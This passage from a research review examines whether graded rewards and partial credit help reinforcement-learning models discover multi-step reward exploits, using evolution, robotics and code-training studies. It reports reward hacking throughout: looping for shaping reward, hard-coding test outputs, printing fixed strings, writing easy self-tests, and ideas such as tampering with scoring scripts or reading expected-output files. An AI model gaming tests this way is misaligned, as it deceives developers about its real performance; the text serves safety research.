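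For the four-step exploit, with γ = 1, the potential could be the fraction of steps completed, so each step adds 0.25 to the model's reward. If the model stops after three steps, the potential drops to zero and the model loses the 0.75 it had gained. If it completes the exploit, it gains and loses 1 in the same way, but it also receives the original reward of 1. The total in each case is therefore the same as with a pass/fail reward.

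Pass rates and rubrics do not subtract partial credit at the end, so a model that fails keeps its 0.75, as it would if the designer had not set the final potential to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse of their theorem: without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which strategy is best. They traced several known failures of reward shaping to this. In one famous failure of the time, a simulated bicycle circled near its starting point to collect rewards for progress. Potential-based rewards cannot cause that problem, because circling returns the model to the same potential and earns nothing overall. Despite this guarantee, *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) observes that designers rarely use pure potential-based shaping and usually write intermediate rewards by hand.

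The theorem rules out new exploits only among the best strategies. If an exploit already earns at least as much of the original reward as the honest solution, it remains just as attractive after shaping. The theorem also describes where learning should end, but real training stops much earlier. Shaping could therefore help a model reach an exploit that the original reward already favoured.

Whether potential-based shaping affects learning depends on the training algorithm. GRPO in its simplest form uses only the total reward of each rollout. Shaping changes all the totals by the same constant, and subtracting the group mean removes that constant, so the advantages don't change. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that, for γ = 1, shaping acts as a baseline and leaves the average policy gradient unchanged even if the algorithm credits each action only with the rewards that come after it. In the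 toy example, the gradient on a step would still be p^k(1 − p) with shaping. The 2,000-fold gain from partial credit comes entirely from the reward that the model keeps when it fails.

Shaping can still make individual updates more or less noisy. *PhysEDA* (2026), which uses shaping to train a model for chip design, notes that a potential reduces the noise if the potential correlates with the final reward. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) shows that shaping can also increase the noise, for example when a state's potential is more than twice the reward of any action available there.

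Wang's prediction reward shows how the guarantee can fail in a language-model agent. It had the same telescoping form, and its total never exceeded 0.1. But its potential measured the accuracy of the agent's own predictions, so it depended on the policy as well as the environment, and the theorem did not apply. In this case, GRPO also compared the rewards of individual steps, and those rewards did not cancel.

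Methods that learn the value of each action, such as Q-learning, can benefit more because they update after every step and so use the shaping reward immediately. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped Q-learner whose initial estimates include Φ. The potential is in effect a first guess about which states are valuable, and a bad guess can slow learning. When the initial values are too low, the time needed to first reach a goal may be exponential in the number of states and actions. In a deterministic environment, optimistic initial values make it polynomial.

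Gupta and colleagues prove that a good guess at each state's value reduces the number of samples needed for learning. Their algorithm uses the guess to limit exploration and to discard parts of the environment that cannot be on the best route. The number of samples then depends mainly on the states that the guess fails to rule out, rather than on all states. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a maze with the goal on one side. Good shaping lets it ignore the other side, which halves the area it must search. The same mechanism could speed up the learning of an exploit if the guess assigns high values to the exploit's intermediate states, because the search would concentrate there. It could also delay the exploit if the guess favours the honest route and keeps the agent away from those states.

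The designer's guess has to contain this information before the first success. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a chain of states in which an agent without any intermediate reward needs at least 2^n − 1 samples on average, where n is the length of one part of the chain. Shaping that learns from the agent's own successes gives it the best strategy immediately after the first success, but does not help it reach that success. With an added bonus for visiting new states, the number of samples needed grows only in proportion to the length of the chain.

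## Evolution and robot experiments with paid and unpaid intermediate steps

The calculations above depend on assumptions about how often a learner takes each step. Experiments with evolving programs and simulated robots do not need those assumptions, and some run the same task with and without partial credit. Nearly all the experiments study goals the researchers wanted the system to reach, so they provide evidence about whether partial credit makes a complex behaviour reachable, but only indirect evidence about exploits.

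### Evolving a complex function

The cleanest comparison comes from evolutionary biology. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida, a platform on which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Copying errors then changed, inserted or deleted instructions at random. A program that read in 32-bit strings and output the correct result of a logic function gained processing time and so reproduced faster.

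Nine functions could earn this reward. Programs had to build each of them from one basic operation, NAND, and the reward doubled with each additional NAND that a function required. The two simplest functions multiplied a program's processing time by 2, and the most complex, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. It takes at least five NANDs, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions. An output with even one wrong bit earned nothing, and a program could collect each reward only once, so the scheme was much like a rubric with nine pass/fail criteria.

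| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the eight simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

When only EQU earned a reward, no population evolved it, even though these populations tried more programs on average than those with partial credit (21.5 million against 12.2 million). They tried more because their genomes stayed shorter and they reproduced faster.

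The middle row covers 36 environments, one for each simpler function or pair of functions that the researchers left unrewarded, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so partial credit could work without rewarding any particular function or pair. The overall rate was somewhat lower than with all nine rewards, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). This matters for exploits because a rubric will rarely give credit for every step of one. But the steps of an exploit often can't replace each other the way the simpler functions in Avida could.

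The 23 populations that evolved EQU did so by very different routes. Mutations occurred in 51 to 721 generations along the line of descent to each population's first EQU program, and EQU depended on 17 to 43 instructions. The immediate parents of these programs performed four to eight of the simpler functions, and each simpler function was missing from at least one parent. In the population that Lenski and colleagues studied most closely, EQU needed 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. Partial credit had kept these pieces of code in the population until one more mutation combined them into EQU. The final step was a single mutation in 19 of the 23 populations and two simultaneous mutations in the other four.

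Some of the necessary steps lowered fitness. In the closely studied population, 18 of the 111 steps up to EQU were harmful, and two of those cut fitness by more than half. One of the two destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first EQU program, the program could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations* (2013) disallowed all harmful mutations in digital organisms. Over the long term, those populations reached lower fitness than ordinary ones, because some harmful mutations had been stepping stones to complex functions.

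This part of the result probably transfers poorly to language models. Only two organisms had the damaged program that led to EQU, and a large population can keep a few poor variants for a short time. A policy gradient method trains a single model, so a step that lowers reward tends to become less frequent unless the same rollout later recovers the lost reward.

The size of the partial credit also mattered in Avida. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford (2011) reduced the benefit of the mutations that produce new functions. With an effect on fitness of about 0.2, only half of the functions evolved. At about 0.075 or less, no new ones evolved, and populations lost those they already had. GRPO should not have a threshold like this when the rollouts in a group differ only in the small reward, because it divides out the scale of the rewards.

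Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that builds on useful simpler ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires exactly that. This is a good answer in biology, but the objection is stronger for reward exploits, because their parts earn credit only by accident. The experiment is strong evidence that partial credit can make a complex function evolve often rather than never, provided that what earns credit overlaps heavily with what the function needs. It doesn't show how common such overlap is in language model training.

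Useful intermediate steps can also evolve without extra reward. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) ran Avida with no extra reward for harder functions. A program needed only one function to obtain resources, and the starting program could already perform the simplest one. The researchers added parasites to half of the populations. These were programs that could infect a host only if they performed at least one of the host's functions. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

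A host benefited from switching to a function that few parasites could perform. Parasites kept the ability to attack earlier types of host, so the functions they could not yet perform were usually more complex. Each intermediate function therefore benefited the host when it appeared, although the researchers had set no graded reward. When the researchers froze the parasite population halfway through, hosts still became more complex than they did without parasites, but less complex than when both sides kept evolving. A developer who repeatedly blocks a model's simplest exploit might create a similar pressure towards more complicated ones.

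### A graded score that led into dead ends

In Avida, programs that scored better were generally closer to EQU. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied a task in which a higher score could mean being further from a solution. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The graded objective was a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal at the end of the attempt, so a robot stuck in a dead end beside the goal scored well. On the hard map, the route to the goal led through areas with much lower scores than the dead ends.

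Their alternative, novelty search, ignored the goal and scored each robot by the distance from its final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones. As a control, they assigned scores at random.

| Map | Graded objective | Novelty search | Random scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
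| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

Lehman and Stanley did not test a pass/fail reward, but the random scores come close to one. Until the first success, a pass/fail reward would give every robot zero, so selection among them would be random. If the random scores are treated as a pass/fail reward, partial credit raised the success rate from about half to 100% on the medium map and did not raise it on the hard one. Both maps used the same scoring formula, robot and algorithm, and differed only in their walls. It is therefore hard to tell from the scoring formula alone whether partial credit will help a learner reach a given behaviour.

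Part of the problem is that a single score doesn't show where a robot is. Lehman and Stanley also ran novelty search with each robot described only by its distance from the goal, so two robots at the same distance counted as identical even if they were at opposite ends of the maze. This version solved the hard map in only 11 of 40 runs. A pass rate likewise doesn't show how a program passes its tests. If two programs each pass 4 out of 10 tests, one may be an unfinished honest solution and the other a list of four hard-coded outputs, and the next improvement to each will be quite different.

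A misleading score can also keep a learner away from an exploit, and novelty search removes that protection because it rewards new behaviour whether or not the designer would like it. Novelty search also did hardly better than the graded objective in a maze with two outer walls removed, where robots could keep reaching new places outside the maze without learning anything about corridors.

### Exploits of the intermediate reward

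A robot in a dead end has come near the goal, but in some other experiments the learner collected the intermediate reward without making any progress.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent had to learn both skills at once, so they added a reward for riding towards the goal. There was no penalty for riding away, and the agent learned to ride in a loop. If each metre of approach earns 1 point and the goal is 100 metres away, a loop 20 metres across earns up to 20 points on the half that approaches the goal and loses none on the other half. Five laps can then earn as much as riding all the way to the goal, and the agent can keep looping. A potential-based reward, as in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, would subtract those points as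 the bicycle rode away.

The loop is arguably a multi-step exploit. The half that leads away from the goal earns nothing but sets up the next approach. The agent learned it anyway because its algorithm also credits an action with rewards that come later. Partial credit was necessary for this exploit, since the loop would have earned nothing if only arrival had been rewarded. However, the agent did not use the loop to obtain the reward for reaching the goal.

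Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, give both a success for partial credit and a set of exploits from the same task. A simulated robot arm had 7.5 seconds, divided into 150 time steps, to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. They compared four rewards, with ten training runs each:

- With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the arm learned nothing.
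- With an additional 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, it learned to grasp, but very slowly.
- With a further 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick, it learned to grasp much sooner but did not get beyond grasping.
- With additional rewards that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the first brick and as the held brick approached the second, it learned the full task.

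The arm mastered grasping under the third reward but still failed to stack, because nothing between grasping and stacking was rewarded. It learned to stack only when it also received a reward of between 0.25 and 0.5, depending on the distance, for carrying the brick towards the second one. This suggests that credit for the early steps of a multi-step exploit may be useless if a long stretch without credit follows. In Avida, a single mutation was usually enough to get from the last rewarded step to the goal, but the arm needed a precise sequence of movements.

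Popov and colleagues ran into several exploits and failures while designing these rewards. In the best-known case, they had calculated the grasping reward, which was meant to detect a lifted brick, from the wrong reference point on the brick. The arm learned to earn the reward by flipping the brick over without grasping it. In another case, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In a third, it held on to the brick instead of stacking it, because it would have stopped receiving the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Popov and colleagues mention these cases only briefly and do not report how often each occurred.

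The arm that kept holding the brick shows how settling for a partial reward can depend on the order in which rewards arrive. The arm was rewarded at every time step, so holding the brick throughout an episode earned at most 0.25 × 150 = 37.5, while successful stacking policies earned over 100. But getting to stacking required a temporary loss of reward. There was a similar trade-off in Avida, where 20 of the 23 mutations that produced EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function. In Avida, however, the loss and the gain came in the same mutation, and the 32-fold reward for EQU was larger than the reward for any one function it replaced.

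None of these exploits became a way of earning the full reward. Flipping the brick, for example, did not bring the arm closer to stacking the bricks. This is usual when an exploit targets the partial credit itself. To lead to the full reward, the behaviour that earns the partial credit would also have to help obtain the rest illegitimately, and these tasks had no way for that to happen.

### Starting closer to the goal

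Popov and colleagues also found a way to learn stacking from the pass/fail reward alone. They ran a controller that could already do the task for a random number of steps, then let the new learner take over, so some episodes began with the brick on the table and others with it almost in place. All runs learned to stack robustly within 1 million time steps, even when tested from the normal starting position. Learning from the normal start with the full set of partial rewards had taken up to 10 million. A simpler method, starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, was not enough with a pass/fail reward.

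Another method changes what counts as success. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push, slide, and pick up and place objects using only pass/fail rewards. When the arm pushed an object to the wrong place, the algorithm also learned from the attempt as if that place had been the target, so almost every failure became a success at some other goal. Ordinary GRPO training on a coding problem can't use this method, because it has neither goals that the developer can swap after an attempt nor an algorithm that can learn from old attempts under a new goal.

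Pretraining may give language models some of the benefit of good starting states. The first programs in Avida could perform no logic function, and Popov and colleagues' networks began with random parameters, but a language model that has read about cheating on tests may usually finish an exploit once it has started one. The result of 0 in 50 for pass/fail rewards in Avida is therefore a poor guide to exploits that a model already knows how to finish. It is more relevant to exploits that are new to the model, where each step is rare even after the model has taken the previous one.

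## Training comparisons of graded and pass/fail rewards for code

Code is well suited to comparing graded and pass/fail rewards for language models, because a developer can compute either reward from the same tests and keep everything else unchanged.

Several groups have compared graded and pass/fail rewards for code, or done something similar. They measured how well the models could program after training, and one group also noticed its models gaming the partial credit, but none counted exploits under both rewards. In most of the experiments, the model writes one program per attempt and never sees a test result, so every exploit available to it has a single step by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. These experiments can still show whether partial credit lets a language model reach behaviour that pass/fail training misses, and the claim about multi-step exploits depends on that.

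### Pass rates on ordinary coding problems

The most careful comparison comes from Li and colleagues, who trained three small open models. They used 3,521 training problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems, and tested the models on 403 newer problems from the same sources. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem. Li and colleagues used each batch for only one update and left out the terms often added to keep a model close to its starting point or to keep its outputs varied.

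In the results below, pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 programs does.

| Model and algorithm | Pass@1, pass/fail reward | Pass@1, pass-rate reward | Pass@16, pass/fail reward | Pass@16, pass-rate reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
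| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The pass-rate reward sped up early training under GRPO, but the pass/fail runs caught up. Pass@1 ended about equal in three of the four comparisons and 2.2 points lower with the pass-rate reward in the fourth. Pass@16 was lower with the pass-rate reward in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points.

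These gaps are small enough to be partly noise. Li and colleagues do not report the spread between repeated runs, and in the Lua experiments of Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, three pass/fail runs with the same settings differed by up to three points. The pass@16 gap had the same direction in all four comparisons, which is some evidence of a real difference, although all four used the same test problems. For the first model under GRPO, the pass/fail run solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate run did not, and the reverse was true for 8. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

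The training problems are more informative about which problems each reward can teach the model to solve. The two GRPO runs of the first model had the same outcome on 97% of these problems. Both solved 2,650 and both failed 774. Of the remaining 97, 52 were solved only by one run and 45 only by the other. If partial credit had helped the model solve problems that pass/fail training could not, the pass-rate run should have solved many more of the problems that the other run failed.

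Li and colleagues also tried two variants on the same model. One gave more weight to harder tests and reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The other used the pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates and pass/fail for the rest, and reached 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the same as the pure pass/fail run.

*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning model, also lists a proportional reward for code among the approaches that did not work. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 updates, once with its usual reward and once with a reward based on the fraction of tests passed. Its system discards every group of rollouts that all earn the same reward, and it discarded only about a third as much data with the proportional reward. But the model trained with the proportional reward ended 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, and its answers grew longer more slowly.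 In Mistral's other runs, longer answers went with higher rewards.

The two Mistral runs had the same number of updates but not the same amount of compute. The proportional run wasted fewer rollouts, so it could have trained longer with the same compute, which might have closed the 2% gap. The usual reward was also not purely pass/fail, since it gave 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer and another 0.9 for passing all the tests. However, Mistral's method divides advantages by their spread across a whole minibatch rather than within each group, so it does not enlarge small differences within a group as GRPO does. Given this and Li and colleagues' RLOO run, GRPO's within-group division is unlikely to be the only cause of the disappointing results.

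These results are mild evidence against the claim as it applies to exploits. A graded reward did not noticeably widen the range of problems the models could solve, so there is little reason to expect it to have widened the range of exploits they could find on the same problems. If anything, the lower pass@16 suggests slightly less variety, which would make rare strategies harder to discover.

### What a pass-rate reward reinforces

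In Li and colleagues' main run, pass rates often took intermediate values. Among the groups whose rewards differed at all, 77.5% contained three or more distinct pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups scored strictly between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues therefore ruled out the possibility that the pass rate made no difference because wrong programs fail nearly every test and seldom earn partial credit.

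So they examined the direction of the updates. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and selected problems on which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. These are the problems where partial credit should help most. For 392 of them, a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, could supply a correct program y. Li and colleagues then applied one small GRPO update based on the 16 failed programs and calculated

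Δ = log π′(y) − log π(y),

where π(y) and π′(y) are the probabilities that the model writes y before and after the update. A positive Δ means that learning from the failures moved the model towards that correct program.

Under a pass/fail reward, Δ is exactly zero because every program in the group earned nothing, while under the pass-rate reward, the values clustered tightly around zero. When Li and colleagues added a rewritten version of the correct program to the group, Δ became noticeably more positive under both rewards. On 20 of the problems, they also applied the update from one failed program at a time. In many groups, some programs pushed the model towards y and others pushed it away, so the effects largely cancelled.

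The test has two weaknesses. Most problems have many correct solutions, and an update could favour one of the others without changing the probability of y. A very small effect could also matter if it is repeated over hundreds of updates. The finding still shows that rewarding a failed program with a good score can move the model away from the solution as well as towards it.

The same method could test the claim about exploits more directly than any of the training comparisons. If y were a program that games the tests, Δ would show whether partial credit moves the model towards an exploit that none of its rollouts yet contains. With pass/fail rewards, Δ would again be exactly zero. Li and colleagues used only correct programs as references.

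To find out why the updates conflicted, they asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with the correct one and label what was wrong with it. They called a program helpful if it was close to the correct solution and looked fixable with a small patch. They called it harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or relied on a heuristic or on fitting the tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both helpful and harmful programs in the same group. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one.

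In one example, the task is to compute, for every cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. One program multiplies all the cells into an enormous integer and divides by each cell. It passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time. Another program is closer to the correct method but has a logical error and passes fewer tests, so the first program gets a higher pass-rate reward.

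Li and colleagues also looked for conflicts, in which a harmful program had a positive advantage and a helpful one had a negative advantage, and found them in 225 of the 392 problems (57.4%). This share depends heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it was between 21.5% and 26.6% across different wordings of the instructions. The reversal in scores varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4% across all the judges and instructions they tried.

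A pass-rate reward can keep reinforcing a shortcut even after the model has found a correct solution. Suppose one program in a group of 16 passes every test, one shortcut passes 84%, and the other fourteen programs each pass 30%. Under GRPO with a pass-rate reward, the correct program gets an advantage of about 3.0 and the shortcut about 2.2, so both become more common. With a pass/fail reward, the correct program gets 3.9 and the shortcut gets −0.26, the same as all the other failures, so the shortcut becomes rarer.

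This makes single-step exploits more plausible under partial credit, but we can't tell from Li and colleagues' labels how often they occurred. The harmful category combines programs that fit the tests with genuine attempts that are slow or use the wrong algorithm, such as the big-integer program, and the paper doesn't report separate counts. The similar final scores suggest that shortcuts did not become dominant. To compare exploit rates, the researchers could apply the test-fitting label to programs from both the pass/fail and pass-rate runs and count those programs separately.

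### Credit for running or printing

Some graded rewards give credit for milestones that come before any test passes, such as producing a program that runs. These rewards are much easier to game than a pass rate. In the Lua experiment described earlier, for example, the model learned to print fixed strings for a reward of 0.2.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving partial credit to programs that pass only the public tests. Most of their problem statements include a sample input with its expected output, while the other tests stay hidden. The models often learned to hard-code the public tests, again presenting the result as a "draft answer". The researchers dropped both partial-credit rewards and give no figures for the second.

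Hard-coding the sample is closer to a multi-step exploit than printing "0" is, because hard-coding would earn the full reward if the model knew all the expected outputs. In this experiment, the model had no way to see the hidden tests. In an agent environment with readable test files, hard-coding could become the last step of a longer exploit, and the model would only have to learn to look for the files first. The experiment shows that a model can learn the last step from partial credit, but not whether it would then learn the earlier one.

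Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use a much more generous version of the same idea. About a quarter of the failures in their benchmark runs were programs that printed nothing, so they decided to reward output explicitly:

| What the program does | Functional reward |
| --- | --- |
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Parses as Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
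| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

This makes up 60% of the total reward. The other 40% comes from a program that scans the code for security problems. A program that only prints "0" has no security problems, so its total is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, compared with 1 for a perfect solution. An honest attempt that parses but crashes gets 0.52 if it also has no security problems. A model whose honest attempts either crash or pass every test would earn more on average by printing "0" if fewer than half of those attempts passed.

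It is unclear whether the model learned to do this. Sijwali and Saha measured syntax, tests passed and security warnings on only 20 problems per model. Their best version wrote valid Python for 60% of the problems, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, and passed at least one test on one problem. Two other versions fell to 15% and 25%. The study did not include a pass/fail run, which Sijwali and Saha list as future work, so it cannot show what effect partial credit had. Its reward table is more useful as an example of how little of the total reward may depend on solving the task.

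### A puzzle that pass/fail training could not solve

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that partial credit can extend the range of problems a language model can solve. The team wanted tasks that the model could not already know, so they based them on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a tape of coloured symbols. The player builds a factory that must accept some tapes and reject others, using parts that read and remove the first symbol or add one at the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for these factories and wrote new puzzles as part of a larger benchmark called DELTA.

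Their main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept exactly those tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, never solved one of these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 puzzles with GRPO, using 48 puzzles per update and 16 attempts at each:

- With a pass/fail reward alone, the model learned nothing, because no attempt ever succeeded.
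- With a pass-rate reward alone, the pass rate rose for about 100 updates and then levelled off. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts passed every test.
- With a pass-rate reward first and then a pass/fail reward, the share of complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates. It then jumped, and the trained model ended up solving essentially all of the puzzles.

The final result includes 100 test puzzles that were not used in training, so the model had very probably learned a general method for the family. Sun and colleagues call the sudden jump grokking, meaning a long period without visible progress followed by rapid success. They saw similar jumps with a second model, Nemotron-14B, on the same puzzles and with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on other tasks. One of those tasks was a set of ball-bouncing simulations, which Qwen3-4B-Instruct learned from a pass/fail reward alone because it could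 already solve a few of the easier ones, so the jump does not require partial credit. In the HAS puzzles, partial credit seems to have led to the first few successes, which the pass/fail reward then reinforced.

The task suggests one explanation for why the pass-rate reward failed on its own, though Sun and colleagues do not describe the partly successful factories. A factory that accepts every tape passes all the tests where the tape should be accepted, and a factory that rejects every tape passes the rest. A model could get a fair amount of reward this way without searching for the pattern, and it may have kept producing such factories until the switch to pass/fail removed the reward for them.

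If that is right, a temporary graded reward may build up complex behaviours, including exploits, better than a permanent one. Verma's handbook recommends a similar two-stage schedule. Its second stage should remove exploits that only collect partial credit, but an exploit that passes every test would keep earning the full reward, and the first stage might have made it possible to learn.

The share of complete solutions hardly moved for 450 updates, or about 32 hours at the speed that Sun and colleagues report, so a developer would have had little warning before it rose. An exploit that developed in the same way could go from almost never appearing to almost always appearing within a small part of a training run.

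Partial credit did not always work, however. On PREPEND, a harder family of puzzles, the pass rate rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. A warm-up can help only if the partial reward brings the model close enough to a complete solution to find one by chance.

Training on related puzzles could replace the partial credit. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, REGEX or COMPR, and then on HAS. The two families were about equally difficult, but the model mastered HAS only after REGEX, which also involves matching patterns in the tape. In COMPR, the factory reads the colours as binary numbers and compares them. This result supports the earlier suggestion that a varied set of tasks can teach a complex behaviour in stages without partial credit within a task. It also shows that the stages have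 to share the right parts, as they did in Avida.

Storing successful attempts and adding them to later groups made the jump happen earlier, although the model then took longer to reach its final performance. A developer who uses this technique for hard problems would presumably also replay a rare exploit that passed all the tests.

### Why one study found a benefit and the other did not

Li and colleagues found no lasting benefit from a pass-rate reward, even when they switched to pass/fail partway through, but Sun and colleagues found that the same kind of switch raised a model's success rate from 0% to nearly 100%. Both results can be correct, because the experiments differed in how often the model succeeded at the start and in how much the tasks had in common.

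The models could already solve many tasks in Li and colleagues' mixed set of problems, so a pass/fail reward had successes to reinforce from the beginning, and what the models learned from easier problems could help with harder ones. In HAS, the pass/fail reward had no successes to reinforce. When Sun and colleagues tried a warm-up on REGEX, which the model could occasionally solve at the start, the model learned faster and more steadily than with pass/fail alone. This result is much closer to the early speed-up that Li and colleagues saw.

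Pass/fail training can work even when the starting model rarely succeeds. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B to write Fortran with a pass/fail reward and a prompt that included some advice about the language. The starting model solved the training problems in only 0.09% of attempts, or 158 out of about 172,000. Each update used 128 programs, so at that rate a correct one would appear once every eight or nine updates. Even so, 6.64% of the programs over the whole run were correct, and the model's score on the Fortran version of LiveCodeBench rose from about 0% to 15%.

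The Fortran successes were probably concentrated in the easiest problems, and learning to avoid syntax errors on those would have helped on all the others. Even so, the result suggests that if a model already produces a complete exploit roughly once in a thousand attempts, a pass/fail reward may well be enough to make it common. Partial credit should make the most difference for exploits that are much rarer than that, but whose parts are common enough for the model to find.

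The studies also differ in how many attempts the model got at each discovery. Over 768 updates, Li and colleagues' model saw each problem about 14 times and wrote about 220 programs for it, so those were its only attempts at a hard problem that needed its own idea. The HAS puzzles all have a similar solution, so every attempt at any of them was a chance to find it, and the model made about 346,000 attempts during the 450 updates before the jump. Sun and colleagues warn that large mixed training sets dilute the signal from the hardest problems.

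Many exploits resemble HAS in this respect. A method of tampering with a scoring script works on every task that uses the script, so the model can practice finding it throughout the training run. Li and colleagues' result is therefore less reassuring about exploits than it first appears, because it mainly concerns solutions that differ from problem to problem, while training can reinforce a general exploit with partial credit from thousands of tasks.

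However, a large and varied set of tasks also helps pass/fail training find general exploits, because an exploit may take less work on some tasks than on others. Sun and colleagues' puzzles were all too hard for this to happen.

HAS also differs from a multi-step exploit because the model writes the whole factory in one answer, and the tests measure how well the complete factory works. A pass-rate warm-up would not help an agent learn to find the file of expected outputs, since finding the file does not change the pass rate.

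### Graded rewards over several turns

Multi-step exploits become possible when the model can revise its program after seeing test results. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study this setting in *Bridging Online and Offline RL*. The model writes a program, receives the result of one public test that the program failed, and tries again. A larger set of hidden tests determines the reward.

Cited results cover ordinary GRPO and VeRPO, two earlier methods that trained Qwen3 8B over several turns. VeRPO adds graded rewards based on the difficulty of the tests. On the first attempt, GRPO solved 28.4% of LiveCodeBench problems and VeRPO solved 29.1%. After three revisions, the scores were 30.5% and 33.1%, widening the gap from 0.7 to 2.6 points. This could mean that graded rewards help more in longer tasks, which would fit the claim about multi-step exploits. But VeRPO also changes how the advantage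 is calculated, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

Chen and colleagues reward their own models for the pass rate on the hidden tests, plus a bonus or penalty for doing better or worse than the earlier programs in the conversation. A bonus for improvement can encourage a two-step exploit in which the model deliberately writes a poor program and then repairs it. The poor program is a setup step because it increases the reward only when the repair follows.

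Their training method should prevent this. A separate reference model writes the earlier programs in advance, and the model in training writes only the next one. The model in training therefore cannot make the earlier programs worse, and it receives no reward for their effect on later turns. The reward is still graded, but the model has no opportunity to learn the setup step. Whether a model can learn a multi-turn exploit from partial credit therefore also depends on whether training passes later rewards back to earlier actions.

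Chen and colleagues did find another kind of gaming. When they put incorrect tests into the feedback, models sometimes abandoned a correct program to satisfy those tests, for example by hard-coding the wrong outputs. In one case, a program that had passed all 16 hidden tests passed only one after the change. Several open and proprietary models did this, including some that Chen and colleagues had not trained, so their graded reward cannot be the sole cause. They suspect reinforcement learning in general is partly responsible. Adding conversations with incorrect tests to the training data made their models more resistant, with the graded reward still in place.

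## An exploit traced through training: a model that writes its own tests

Most of the coding experiments above used fixed tests, so the models had no setup step to learn. In the Test-driven Development experiment of Farquhar and colleagues, described in the first section, the model writes its own tests. Transcripts from different points in training show how the model learned to make these tests easy.

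### The task and its rewards

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash with a policy gradient method on 649 short Python problems, each of which the model worked on in two turns. In the first turn, it wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. In the second, it wrote its program with the problem and the tests in view. Every problem also came with ten to twenty reference tests, which were not used to calculate the reward.

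| Part of the reward | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Rating of the tests | 0 to 0.1 |
| Writing exactly ten tests | up to 0.1 |
| Badly formatted tests | −0.01 |
| Fraction of its own tests that the program passes | 0 to 1 |
| Length of the program | −0.002 per character |
| Failure of the system that runs the tests | −1 |

The rating came from a frozen copy of the same model. It gave each test 1 point if the input was valid and the expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The figure in the table is the average score over all the tests, multiplied by 0.1.

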